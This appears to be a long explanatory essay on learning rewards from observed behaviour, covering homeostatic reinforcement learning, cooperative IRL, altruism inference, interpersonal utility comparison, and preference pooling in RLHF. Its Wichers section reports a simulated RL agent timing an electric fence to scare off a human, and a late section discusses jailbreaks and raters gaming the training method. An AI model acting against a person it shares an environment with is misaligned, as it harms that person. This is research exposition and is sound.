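Participants chose their own best machine about equally often after watching either player, but they chose their worst machine more often after watching the player with different tastes. A model in which participants inferred the payouts fitted their choices better than one in which they copied, even though the copying model could reverse what it learned from the dissimilar player. The two models differed most over the machine that was neither the best nor the worst, which a simple reversal handles badly.

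The scans suggest that participants tracked the two sets of values separately. Activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in thinking about other minds, rose with a machine's value to the player being watched, whether or not the participant shared that player's tastes. Collette and colleagues found no region where activity followed the value of the player's choices to the participant, but one may still exist, since a scanner can miss weak signals.

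The participants had learned each player's tastes beforehand and passed a test on them. An observer who knows only what Ana likes has no such information about Ben.

### Thirst and salt

Ben avoids peanuts because he is allergic to them, though he may love the flavour. Ana would avoid them too if she developed the same allergy. Two agents can have the same reward function and still disagree about an outcome because their bodies are in different conditions.

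Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, give a formula for this. The body tries to keep quantities such as water, glucose and temperature near a set point, and an outcome is rewarding if it brings the body closer to that point. In its simplest form,

reward = distance from the set point before − distance after

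Suppose an animal is ten units of water below its set point. Drinking ten units reduces its distance to the set point from 10 to 0, so the reward is 10. For an animal already at its set point, the same drink increases the distance from 0 to 10, so the reward is −10. An animal that starts five units below ends up five units above, so its distance is unchanged and the reward is 0. Not drinking also leaves the distance unchanged and has a reward of 0, so a positive reward here means that drinking is better than not drinking.

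An observer who has watched only thirsty animals will conclude that ten units of water are worth 10, and so overestimate their value to an animal that has had enough. The observer can correct this by adding the animal's water level to the state, without changing the reward function. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* studies simulated agents that have to feed themselves, and likewise treats their bodies as part of the environment.

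The full theory covers several needs at once. One version that fits its requirements is

drive = √(thirst⁴ + hunger⁴)

where thirst and hunger are distances from their set points, and the reward is the fall in drive. If an animal is short by ten units of water and isn't hungry, drinking ten units lowers its drive from 100 to 0, for a reward of 100. If it is short by twenty, the same drink lowers its drive from 400 to 100, for a reward of 300. But if it is short by ten and has a hunger of 10 as well, its drive falls only from 141 to 100, for a reward of 41. Keramati and Gutkin cite experiments in which one need reduced the appetite for something unrelated, and remark that nobody plays chess on an empty stomach. Predicting how much an animal wants water can therefore require knowing about more than its thirst.

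They also prove that an animal that discounts the future and maximises this reward will act exactly like one that minimises its total discounted drive, because the two goals differ only in scale and by potential shaping. Behaviour in one environment therefore can't show whether an animal enjoys quenching its thirst or just dislikes being thirsty.

An animal's preferences also depend on what it can sense. Keramati and Gutkin describe an older experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to their mouths, but not one that delivered the same amount straight to their stomachs. They propose that the brain estimates from taste how much a drink will help. An observer who measured only the water in the body would expect the animals to find both keys equally attractive.

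*Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) provides striking evidence that bodily condition can reverse a preference. Whenever a particular metal lever appeared in a rat's cage, a tube squirted water about three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. The rats learned to turn away from the lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. A different lever was paired with sugar water, and the rats learned to approach and nibble it.

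After pairing each lever with its taste at least 50 times, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that made their bodies respond as if they were short of sodium. The next day, the levers appeared without any salt or sugar. The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared that day, sniffed and nibbled it within seconds, and pressed it over ten times as much as on any earlier day. That much salt had disgusted them every time they had tasted it. Their response to the sugar lever did not change, and they still ignored a third lever that had never predicted anything.

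The rats also wanted the salt itself. That night they drank about 21 ml of a weaker salt solution, compared with under 3 ml normally. Several days later, when their sodium had returned to normal, the lever attracted them much less, although they had not tasted the very salty water again.

An observer who had recorded all the earlier trials would have been confident that rats dislike the lever, and more such trials would have made the observer more confident. A method that stores a value for the lever and updates it only after each taste would also have predicted avoidance, at least until the rats tasted the salt again. Robinson and Berridge conclude that the brain recalculates how attractive a cue is when the animal meets it, using what the animal has learned and the current state of its body. They acknowledge that earlier experience with the sugar lever may have helped the rats treat a piece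 of metal as attractive.

*Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* found a matching reversal in the brain. When normal rats tasted salt, the activity of their dopamine neurons fell below its usual level. After sodium depletion, the same taste produced larger peaks in activity than sugar had. Bodily need may explain few such reversals with food, because the study's researchers know of no other food that can be either a punishment or a reward depending on the body's condition. Hunger and thirst usually change how much an animal wants something, which is a smaller problem for an observer than a switch between good and bad. Such switches may be quite common outside food. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* mentions that warmth is more rewarding to someone who is cold, and coolness to someone who is hot.

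According to *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, the vast majority of reinforcement learning theories don't address how the body's condition changes the value of a nutrient. A reward learned with such a model averages over whatever bodily conditions occurred in the recordings.

### The robot that wants coffee

Ana makes coffee every morning, and an observer infers that drinking it has a reward of 10 for her. Her choices can't show whether this reward is for "I drink coffee" or for "Ana drinks coffee", because both are true whenever she drinks coffee. The difference appears only when another agent adopts this reward as its own.

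A self-referring reward is defined by what happens to whoever holds it. Suppose a robot has learned from watching Ana in the mornings, and there is one cup of coffee left in the pot. If the robot has copied "I drink coffee", it gets 10 for keeping the cup and 0 for giving it to Ana. If its reward is "Ana drinks coffee", those values are swapped. The robot watched the same mornings in both cases, but it competes with Ana for the coffee only in the first.

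An observer can record Ana's preference as "I have coffee" or "Ana has coffee", and which version to use depends on the purpose. To predict what Ben will do in the morning, the observer should use the first, since Ben presumably wants his own coffee. With the second, the observer would predict that Ben makes coffee for Ana. To build a robot that helps Ana, the observer should use the second. Some rewards don't need to specify who the outcome happens to. If Ana wants the office to be free of smoke, a robot can copy that wish unchanged.

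*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses the coffee example to reject the simple plan of learning a person's reward function and giving it to a robot, and calls the flaw easy to fix.

The fix is the game in which the human and the robot both receive the human's reward. A set of numbers, θ, represents the human's preferences, such as how much she likes coffee and tea. At the start, the game draws θ and the initial state from a probability distribution that both players know, but only the human sees θ. At each step, both players see the current state, choose an action, and then see each other's action. The reward depends on the state, the two actions and θ. The actions also affect the probabilities of the next state.

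Because the robot's reward is the same as the human's, it has a reason to find out what she likes, and she has a reason to show it. In the paper's example, the human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ to her and each staple is worth 1 − θ.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so Ana likes staples slightly more. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that started with every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely, and assumed she was acting as if alone, would conclude that θ was somewhere below 0.5 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth only 1, but the robot concludes that she likes both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own items to gain 4.1 on the robot's. Ordinary IRL assumes that a person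 does what would be best if she were alone, but the best behaviour can be different when she has a helper.

The game solves the problem of who gets the coffee by assuming that the robot has no desires of its own. The robot can therefore go wrong only through not knowing θ, whereas in economics an employee may work against an employer because the employee has their own desires. The game also assumes that the human knows her own preferences, that they never change, and that both players can see the whole state.

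The last of these assumptions matters when a change in someone's body reverses whether an outcome is good for them. With a fixed θ, Ana can still want her first coffee and not her fifth, as long as the state includes how much coffee she has already had. But a real robot can't see what she drank at home, so even if it aims only to maximise her reward, it could still bring her a cup that makes her feel ill. The paper also considers only one human, and leaves open what a robot should do for several people with competing aims.

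### Knowing what upsets someone

A machine can learn what someone wants without sharing their reward. It may do so just because that person can get in its way.

Wichers (2020), in *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences*, trained a simulated agent to collect apples near a simulated human. If the agent took too many, the human became angry and started taking apples back, which reduced the agent's reward. The agent could press a button to switch on an electric fence that scared the human away. Using the fence also reduced the agent's reward, so the best strategy was to switch it on only when the human was about to become angry.

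Wichers then tested whether the agent's neural network contained information about the human's mood. He trained a second, smaller network to predict whether the human was displeased from the activity in the last hidden layer of the agent's network, using only 50 labelled examples. For comparison, he trained another on the raw image of the environment. He scored both by AUC, the probability that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1.

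The agent's network scored 0.93, compared with 0.80 for the raw image. A single neuron from the network scored 0.88. When Wichers trained an agent that lost nothing if the human took its apples, that agent's network scored 0.79, about the same as the raw image. The first agent apparently learned to track the human's displeasure because it affected the agent's own reward.

Wichers hoped to use such a predictor as a new reward function to make the agent serve the human, but left that for future work. The agent in the experiment worked against the human, using its knowledge to time an electric fence. The human was also extremely simple. A network that had learned when the agent was about to lose apples would do well on this test even if it represented nothing else about what the human wanted.

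A follow-up found that the approach still did better than training on the raw image in a similar world of apples and fences, but not in an environment based on the video game Doom. There, a monster stood in for the human, and the task was to predict whether it was attacking the agent or another character. With little labelled data, predictors that used the agent's network did no better than one trained directly on what the agent saw, and the team dropped the project. One possible explanation for the Doom result is that the agent's network helps only when a preference is hard to read from the environment but simple enough for the agent to have learned.

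### Rivals and altruists

When Ana and Ben play chess, both have the self-referring reward "I win". An observer who learns this reward from Ana can use it to predict Ben, as long as "I" then refers to Ben. But a robot that helps Ana win makes Ben lose, whereas it could make coffee for both of them.

Young children seem to find this kind of conflict harder to act on than to describe. Proft (2021) found that three-year-olds were better at describing people's desires than people's beliefs, even when the desires were incompatible. But in a competition, the same children had difficulty choosing the more desired option.

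In chess, the rules make one player's win the other's loss. Elsewhere, how much people care about each other's success varies from person to person. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, represent this with a weight, λ. For two people,

Ana's total reward = Ana's own reward + λ × Ben's own reward

Ana and Ben each have their own λ. If Ana's is positive, she is better off when Ben gets what he wants. If it is 0, she doesn't care whether he does, and if it is negative, she would rather he didn't. In a larger group, the average of the others' own rewards takes the place of Ben's.

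When both weights are −1, Ana's total reward is her own reward minus Ben's, and Ben's total is his own reward minus Ana's, so any gain for one is an equal loss for the other, as in chess. When both weights are 1, they have the same total reward and cooperate fully. The robot in the coffee game also fits the formula, since it has no reward of its own and a weight of 1 on the human's.

An observer who doesn't know λ can get even the sign of Ana's own reward wrong. If she takes the last cup of coffee, she may enjoy coffee, or she may want to stop Ben from having it. Suppose coffee has a reward of −1 for her and 10 for Ben, and her λ is −0.5. Taking the cup is then worth −1 to her and leaving it for Ben is worth −5, so she drinks it even though she doesn't like coffee. A robot that inferred she likes coffee and brought her more would make her worse off.

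Kindness causes the opposite mistake. Suppose Ana leaves the last cup of coffee. She may dislike coffee, or she may like it but leave it for Ben. If her reward for coffee is 6, Ben's is 10 and λ is 0.8, leaving the cup is worth 8 to her and taking it is worth 6. Watching her with a different colleague can separate the two explanations. If that colleague's reward for coffee is only 2, a kind Ana who likes coffee will take the cup, because leaving it is worth only 1.6 to her. If she dislikes coffee, she will leave it again.

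Villin and Dimitrakakis prove a general version of this, assuming that each agent follows softmax choice in response to how the others behave. If the observer sees every agent in two groups, and the other members behave differently enough in each, the observer can identify every λ exactly and every agent's own reward up to a constant. The behaviour is different enough if it passes a version of the rank test that Rolland and colleagues used for environments, which applies here because a new partner changes what an agent's actions lead to. One extra agent can be enough. In a two-player game, three agents can form three pairs, so the observer sees each agent with two partners.

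A test of the idea used a simulated kitchen with three chefs, two of whom worked each shift. One chef got a reward for cooking, one for delivering meals and one for both, and all three were indifferent or slightly hostile to their colleagues. The observer had 1,000 recordings in total. On a scale where random guessing gives an average error of 1, the error in the inferred weights was 0.008 when the recordings covered all three pairs and 0.076 when they covered only one. For the chefs' own rewards, the errors were 0.016 and 0.225.

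The researchers then replaced one chef with an AI partner and set its λ to values from −8 to 8. Using the rewards learned from all three pairs, the AI could be as helpful or obstructive as they specified, although none of the recorded chefs had been kind. An existing method that learned from one pair was much less accurate about the chefs' own rewards. When the researchers increased the λ of an AI that used this method, its partner did no better and sometimes did worse. A machine can put a large positive weight on someone's reward and still harm them if it has learned that reward incorrectly.

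All the chefs were simulated, and the method needs environments small enough for exact calculation. The model also assumes that the agents know one another's own rewards, which is more plausible for old colleagues than for strangers. For real people, the most doubtful assumption is probably that each person has the same λ towards everyone. If Ana leaves coffee for her friends and takes it from people she dislikes, no single λ describes her. An observer who compares her behaviour with different colleagues may mistake her different feelings about them for evidence of how much she likes coffee.

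## Whether a single reward function could describe everyone

Ana would avoid peanuts too if she had Ben's allergy, so someone who wants to carry rewards over from one person to another can reply that the observer left out an input. On this view, everyone has the same reward function,

R(outcome, characteristics)

and people value outcomes differently because their characteristics differ. For example, R(peanuts, no allergy) might be 2 and R(peanuts, allergy) might be −50. Ana gets 2 from peanuts today and would get −50 if she became allergic.

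The characteristics can include bodily condition, which reversed the value of salt for rats, as well as age, skill and upbringing. The reply is bold because it holds only if some such list accounts for every difference between people.

Even if the claim is true, it does little to help the observer who ordered peanuts for the whole office. Watching Ana for a month shows how someone without an allergy values peanuts, but it provides no evidence about R(peanuts, allergy). One function could therefore describe everyone and still be impossible to learn from one person.

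### Music and heroin

Stigler and Becker (1977) gave the best-known defence of a shared function in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*. They proposed that "tastes neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people", and compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which are the same for everyone and will still be there next year. On their view, when two people behave differently, economists should keep looking for a difference in prices or incomes.

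To make it plausible that everyone has the same tastes, Stigler and Becker treated tastes as being about what a household produces with goods, time and skill, such as the appreciation of music. Each of these products has a shadow price, which is the household's cost of producing one more unit. Two households with identical tastes can face very different shadow prices.

Their main example is music. The economist Alfred Marshall had remarked that the more good music people hear, the more they tend to like it. Stigler and Becker explain this without a change in taste. They say that listening builds skill, which reduces the time needed for a given amount of appreciation. Suppose an hour of listening gives Ana one unit of appreciation at first and two units after some years. Each unit then takes half as long, so she consumes more of them. If she goes from 10 units a month to 30, her listening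 time rises from 10 hours to 15. If she goes only to 15 units, it falls to 7.5 hours. Her listening time therefore grows only if she more than doubles the units she consumes.

Each use of heroin reduces the euphoria that later doses will produce, so euphoria becomes more expensive. Suppose one dose gives 10 units of euphoria at first and 5 units later. A user who cuts back only from 10 units to 8 then needs 1.6 doses. They use more heroin and enjoy it less, even though their tastes haven't changed. Stigler and Becker conclude that heroin is addictive because demand for euphoria barely responds to its price, whereas people usually say that addiction causes the weak response.

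This makes the theory testable, because economists can estimate how strongly demand responds to price from what people do when prices change. A strong response suggests an addiction like music, and a weak one suggests an addiction like heroin.

Stigler and Becker explain other differences in the same way. Young people adapt faster than older people when an economy changes. This could happen even if both groups had the same tastes, including the same openness to new things, because older people have skills suited to the old economy and fewer years to benefit from learning new ones.

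These examples show that constant tastes can explain behaviour that seems to contradict them, but not that tastes are in fact constant. Stigler and Becker accept that their thesis can't be proved directly and ask readers to judge it by its usefulness. They also say they would welcome an explanation of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart. An observer who has watched only Ana most needs to predict this kind of difference between people.

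### Being Ana or being Ben

The economist John Harsanyi used a function of the same form to compare how well off people are. Suppose someone has a spare concert ticket and wants to give it to whichever friend would enjoy it most. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, writes each friend's utility as

V(position, characteristics)

The position covers the person's resources and circumstances. The characteristics cover the genes, education and experience that explain their tastes. V represents the laws of psychology, so it is the same for everyone.

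Harsanyi admits that we know very little about V and have to rely on poor personal estimates of it, especially when we judge people from other cultures. He describes meeting admirers of a very obscure kind of abstract art and says he might never be able to tell whether they really enjoy it or are deceiving themselves. But he argues that a comparison can be meaningful even if it is mistaken.

Extended preferences are an attempt to base such comparisons on what people prefer. They rank combinations of a person and a situation, such as being Ana with peanuts and being Ben with peanuts. Being Ben includes having his tastes and his peanut allergy. Most people would presumably rather be Ana with peanuts, because the peanuts would put Ben in hospital.

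In *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, Greaves and Lederman (2016) argue that Ana can have a preference between being herself and being Ben, even though she can't become him. People often prefer things they know won't happen, as when someone with an incurable illness would prefer to be well. But nobody can choose between being Ana and being Ben, so an observer who records only choices has no direct evidence of these preferences.

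Harsanyi also argued that everyone's extended preferences are ultimately the same. Suppose one person would rather have an adventurous life and a taste for adventure, while another would rather have a quiet life and a taste for quiet. Something must have caused this difference, such as their upbringing. Harsanyi included these causes in the description of each life. Both people would then be comparing the same complete descriptions, and he thought they would agree.

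### A cause of preference is not an object of preference

In *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, Broome (1993) replies that including a cause in the description doesn't stop it from influencing the person comparing the lives. Broome is an academic and values adding to knowledge. He would rather be an academic with an academic's values than a financial adviser with a financial adviser's values, and he expects a financial adviser to prefer the opposite. He knows he would care less about knowledge if he were an adviser, but he has to judge both lives by the values he has now.

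Broome also considers another argument for agreement. If he had every characteristic of the adviser, nothing of his own personality would be left, so the adviser's life would be exactly as good for him as it is for the adviser. The same is true for anyone else who imagines living it. Broome accepts this but denies that everyone must therefore have the same preference, because two rational and well-informed people can weigh knowledge and luxury differently. This reply is more open to dispute than his point about causes, because someone who thinks that only happiness makes a life good would say that one of the two people is wrong.

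His point about causes also applies to R(outcome, characteristics). In one of his examples, a person's preferences between comfort and excitement depend on age:

U = (age/100) × log(comfort) + (1 − age/100) × log(excitement)

Suppose comfort is 100 and excitement is 10, so their base-10 logarithms are 2 and 1. U then rises from 1.2 at age 20 to 1.8 at age 80, as if this person would like to be older. Dividing U by age/100 gives another function that predicts exactly the same choices at every age, but it falls from 6 to 2.25 over the same period. Neither function is therefore evidence of whether the person wants to be older.

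Likewise, if we added 100 to every reward for people with an allergy and left everyone else's rewards unchanged, nobody's choices would change. A function that takes people's characteristics as inputs can therefore describe everyone's choices and still be, in effect, a separate ranking for each kind of person, with no comparison between kinds.

This is a minor problem for Stigler and Becker, who wanted to explain behaviour, but a serious one for anyone who wants to use the same function to conclude that Ana is better off than Ben.

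People can sometimes choose their characteristics. If Ben can pay to have his allergy treated, his decision is evidence of how he ranks life with and without it. Broome allows for this, since a cause of someone's preferences can also be something they have preferences about. But the decision is evidence only of how Ben ranks the two lives given his present values.

### When people disagree about whose life is better

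If extended preferences differ, comparing people requires some way of combining them. Greaves and Lederman show how this can go wrong. Suppose the office can have a party or a quiet lunch, and Ana and Ben would each prefer the party. Suppose also that everyone, including Ana and Ben, would rather be Ana at the lunch than Ben at the party, and would rather be Ben at the lunch than Ana at the party. A ranking that respects all these preferences has to go in a circle:

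- Ana at the party is better than Ana at the lunch, because Ana prefers it.
- Ana at the lunch is better than Ben at the party, because everyone prefers it.
- Ben at the party is better than Ben at the lunch, because Ben prefers it.
- Ben at the lunch is better than Ana at the party, because everyone prefers it.

Ana's preferences are consistent. From best to worst, she ranks Ben at the lunch, Ana at the party, Ana at the lunch, and Ben at the party. But she disagrees with Ben about which event would be better for him.

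The circle could not arise if everyone had to rank Ben's situations as Ben does. Greaves and Lederman argue that rational and well-informed people could rank them differently. For example, an academic might think so little of banking that she would rather be an academic with a banker's tastes than a banker with those same tastes.

They consider two stricter standards of rationality. One requires people to prefer whatever is in fact better, but lets them disagree when neither life is better. A single dissenter, such as someone who thinks education is a curse, then prevents a comparison, so hardly any comparisons between people are possible. The other standard requires everyone's preferences to match exactly the facts about what is better. This makes the theory circular, because a life is better if rational people prefer it, and people are rational only if they prefer the better life.

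In a companion paper, *Aggregating extended preferences* (2016), Greaves and Lederman prove a related result about rules for combining extended preferences. Suppose a rule follows unanimous preferences, treats people alike, ranks A above C whenever it ranks A above B and B above C, and compares two lives using only people's preferences between those two. If preferences can vary enough, then every person has a veto over a wide range of comparisons. They suggest giving up the last condition, for instance by choosing the ranking that has the fewest pairwise disagreements with people's own rankings, but they don't yet have a complete proposal.

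All this is a problem for theories that define well-being by preferences alone. It doesn't show that comparisons are impossible. Broome thinks some are obviously true, as do Greaves and Lederman. Queen Victoria, for example, was better off than an average Roman slave.

### Enough characteristics can fit anything

It is easy to find a function that fits everyone if anything can count as a characteristic. The characteristic could be the person's name, so that R(peanuts, Ana) is 2 and R(peanuts, Ben) is −50. This function fits Ana and Ben perfectly but doesn't predict anyone else's choices. A characteristic such as "likes salty food" is hardly better if the observer can learn it only from the snack choices it is meant to explain.

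Stigler and Becker make a similar complaint about explanations based on taste, which they say offer "endless degrees of freedom". But an economist who can't measure someone's musical skill can also assume whatever amount fits the person's behaviour. Stigler and Becker defend their approach by arguing that prices and incomes have to obey general laws, such as that people buy less of something when its price rises. They call their hypothesis trivial, because economists who follow it only have to apply standard theory as widely as possible, but also demanding, because those economists must not give up on hard cases.

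The hypothesis is informative only if observers can measure the characteristics without looking at the choices in question. A doctor can test for an allergy, and a diary can show how many hours someone has spent listening to music. Without such measurements, a shared function resembles the principle of charity, which starts by assuming that other people are much like us.

### Why choices don't fix a common scale

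Suppose a manager has to order the same lunch for Ana and Ben, and wants to choose the one with the higher total utility.

| | Curry | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 1 |
| Ben | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 3 | 5 |

Pizza wins. But the numbers 20 and 10 describe Ana's preferences just as well as 2 and 1 do, because she would make the same choices in every situation, including choices between gambles. With 20 and 10, curry wins by 21 to 14. As *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* puts it, "the unit of utility for each individual is arbitrary".

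Adding a constant to all of Ana's utilities can't change which lunch has the higher total, because both totals rise by the same amount. But it can change who seems worse off. If they have pizza, Ana has 1 and Ben has 4, but adding 10 to Ana's utilities gives her 11. Harsanyi points out that different moral theories need different comparisons. Maximising the total requires comparing how much each person gains, while helping whoever is worst off, as in the philosopher John Rawls's theory of justice, requires comparing how well off each person is.

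Softmax choice doesn't supply a common unit, because choices don't reveal anyone's noise scale. With a noise scale of 1 for both people, Ana would choose curry 73 per cent of the time and Ben would choose pizza 95 per cent of the time. An observer could infer gaps of 1 and 3 from these frequencies and order pizza, but only by setting the noise scale to 1 for everyone, which assumes that everyone is equally careful.

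In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng defends comparisons of utility between people with an idea from the economist Francis Edgeworth, the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice. If each of these increases counts equally, people who notice finer differences will have more influence on the total, and it isn't obvious that they should.

### Equal ranges and other remedies

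The simplest remedy is the zero-one rule, which scores each person's worst option 0 and their best option 1. If curry and pizza are the only options, Ana and Ben tie.

Suppose the menu also has a soup, which has a utility of 0 for both Ana and Ben on their original scales. Ana's scores are now 1 for curry and 0.5 for pizza, while Ben's are 0.25 and 1, so pizza wins 1.5 to 1.25. But if Ben detests the soup and gives it −26, his score for curry rises to 0.9 and curry wins 1.9 to 1.5, even though neither of them would ever order the soup.

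Greaves and Lederman give another reason to doubt the rule. Kate may care far more about ice cream flavours than John does, but if flavours are the only options, the rule has to treat the difference between best and worst flavour as equally important to both of them. Applying the rule to every conceivable option would reduce this problem, but it is unclear what counts as conceivable, and no record of anyone's choices could cover every such option.

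According to Weintraub's *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, the philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that the zero-one rule is the only way to compare different people's preferences, and that the rule is unfair. Hausman took this as a reason not to identify well-being with getting what one prefers. Weintraub disputes that the rule is the only way to make such comparisons.

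*Statistical normalization methods* recommends equalising the variance of people's utilities instead of the range, on the grounds that this best gives everyone an "equal say". In the lunch example, equalising the variance gives the same answers as the zero-one rule, choosing pizza when the soup is the mild one and curry when it is the one Ben detests.

Armstrong and three colleagues looked for a principled method, but he reports in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that, in a certain sense, they failed to find one. He also notes that if a method respects unanimous preferences and doesn't let one person decide everything, irrelevant options will affect its results and people will be able to exploit it by lying. In the mild soup case, for example, Ana could exploit the zero-one rule by claiming that pizza is as bad as the soup. Pizza's total would then fall to 1, and she would get her curry.

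A manager who has to order lunch can reasonably aim to give everyone an equal say. But that aim reflects a view about fairness, and a method can achieve it without finding out who wants their lunch more.

Friends often seem able to tell whose preference is stronger, and they agree more as they get to know each other. Narens and Luce (1983) suspect that this is the main reason people think utilities can be compared, and argue that it is probably not a good reason. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, takes a more modest approach, accepting that some comparisons have no answer and modelling them as an incomplete ranking of physical and psychological states. Such a ranking could put Queen Victoria above the slave and leave Ana and Ben's lunches unranked.

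### Telling a shared function from similar ones

People with similar characteristics will behave alike whether they share one reward function or have several similar ones. To tell the difference, observers need to study people whose characteristics vary widely and measure those characteristics separately from the people's choices.

One way to test whether people share a reward function is to fit it to some of them and then predict what others will do from their characteristics alone. If the function is shared, it should also work for unusual combinations of characteristics, such as an allergic person who loves salty food, and giving each person their own adjustable weights should improve predictions of new choices only slightly. If personal weights help a lot, either people have different functions or the list of characteristics is incomplete. The same ambiguity arises with models fitted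 to mixed populations.

Watching people whose characteristics change is a stronger test. Suppose a treatment cures Ben's allergy. If peanuts are worth 2, an apple 1 and skipping the snack 0 to people without an allergy, softmax choice with a noise scale of 1 predicts that he will take peanuts on 67 per cent of days. Suppose he takes them on only 24 per cent. Stigler and Becker might reply that Ana has had years of practice at enjoying peanuts. If that explains the difference, Ben should eat more of them as he gains experience. If he is still at 24 per cent after several years, practice is probably not the explanation. An observer could then look for another characteristic, such as a lingering fear of peanuts, but would have to measure it and check that it also predicts what other people do after treatment.

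If Ben ends up choosing exactly as Ana does, that would be good evidence that the allergy explained their disagreement. It wouldn't show that they enjoy peanuts equally, because multiplying all of Ben's utilities and his noise scale by 10 wouldn't change any of his choices.

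## Learning from many people at once

An observer who doesn't know which characteristics matter can still pool everyone's choices and fit a single reward function to them. Language model developers routinely do this when they train on human feedback. If people want opposite things, the fitted reward function may not match what any of them wants.

### One reward for likes and allergies

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a neural network, called a reward model, to give each response a number that accounts for those picks. The usual link between the numbers and the picks is the Bradley–Terry model:

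P(A chosen over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

This is softmax choice between two options, with the noise scale set to 1. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce responses with a high reward.

Suppose 100 people each choose between getting peanuts and getting nothing. Sixty of them value peanuts at 1, and the other 40, who are allergic, value them at −10. Nobody makes a mistake, so 60 per cent choose peanuts. If the reward for getting nothing is set to 0, the fitted reward for peanuts is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. But the average value of peanuts is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−10), or −3.4. A machine that maximises the fitted reward will give everyone peanuts.

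The Bradley–Terry model has no variable for the allergy, so it treats the 40 refusals as noise from people who mildly like peanuts. The fit would be the same whether peanuts were worth −1,000 or −1 to the people with allergies, but the average would be negative in the first case and 0.2 in the second. The record therefore can't show whether peanuts are good or bad on average, even if we assume that one person's units can be compared with another's.

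### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls the allergy hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model. In RLHF, hidden context usually includes who made each choice and, if some people were judging helpfulness and others safety, which criterion they used.

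If data is unlimited and every pair of options comes up equally often, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to many people's pooled choices provably ranks options by their Borda count. An option's Borda count, which some elections use to rank candidates, is the average probability that people choose it over the alternatives.

This can produce surprising results when there are more than two options. Suppose 60 people like peanuts best, then apples, then crackers, while the other 40 like apples best, then crackers, then peanuts. Peanuts beat both apples and crackers by 60 to 40, and apples beat crackers by 100 to 0.

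| Snack | Average share of choices won | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 70% | 0.3 |
| Peanuts | 60% | 0 |
| Crackers | 20% | −1.2 |

The fitted model ranks apples first and predicts that 58 per cent of people would choose an apple over peanuts, although 60 per cent actually chose peanuts. Without the questions about crackers, peanuts would have ranked first.

Here the result favours the people who dislike peanuts, so it isn't always worse for the minority than a majority vote would be. Siththaranjan and colleagues also give an example where it hurts a minority. A company trains a chatbot to help students apply to American universities, and most of its customers have high incomes. These customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for university, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. The majority gains a little, but low-income students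 may never learn how they could afford to go.

Borda count has this effect because it replaces each person's value for an option with the option's percentile in that person's ranking. An option can't fall below last place, however much someone hates it. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this can also protect people, since a rule that gave full weight to extreme preferences could let a few people who hold them dominate everyone else.

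Pooling ranks options by their average value when people disagree about every option to the same degree and in the same pattern, and when their deviations from the average on one option are independent of their deviations on the others. The snack example doesn't meet these conditions, because people disagree far more about peanuts than about apples. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that any method that turns comparisons into a single ranking will get the order of the averages wrong for some population, even with unlimited data.

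Borda count also gives people a reason to lie. In the example with three snacks, the 60 people who like peanuts best could claim to prefer crackers to apples. Peanuts would still win 60 per cent of their comparisons, but crackers would now win 50 per cent and apples only 40, so peanuts would come first. A group of raters who understood the training method could shift a chatbot's behaviour in the same way.

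### Estimating a spread of values

The same example suggests that people disagree about peanuts. Everyone prefers apples to crackers, yet people choose peanuts over either one 60 per cent of the time. If peanuts had the same value for everyone, people should choose them more often over crackers than over apples. A model can account for the equal rates by giving peanuts a wide range of values, so that some people like them more than both alternatives and others like them less than both.

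Distributional preference learning, the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, estimates such a range for every option. In one version, each option has a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and

P(A chosen over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ converts its input into a probability using the normal distribution. Another version gives a separate probability to each of several evenly spaced values, so it can represent two distinct groups. Neither version can recover the −3.4, because the choices don't contain it.

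In 2023, the team tested the method on a public dataset of chatbot responses. In half the comparisons, people judged which response was more helpful, and in the other half, which was less harmful. The researchers combined the two halves without giving the model labels to distinguish them, and measured how much of the variation in value came from the responses themselves rather than from hidden context. The method detected the disagreement between the two halves, since with the normal distribution this share was 89 per cent for the helpfulness data alone and 77 per cent for the harmlessness data alone, but only 53 per cent for the combined data.

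The spread can also help a machine avoid harm. The researchers tested this with jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data gave the harmful answer the higher score for 25 per cent of them. This fell to 13 per cent when the researchers used the version with separate probabilities and scored each answer by the bottom 1 per cent of its estimated range. Accuracy on ordinary questions about helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 per cent. When they scored answers by their average instead, the same version gave the harmful answer the higher score for 32 per cent of the prompts, so the improvement came from the cautious scoring.

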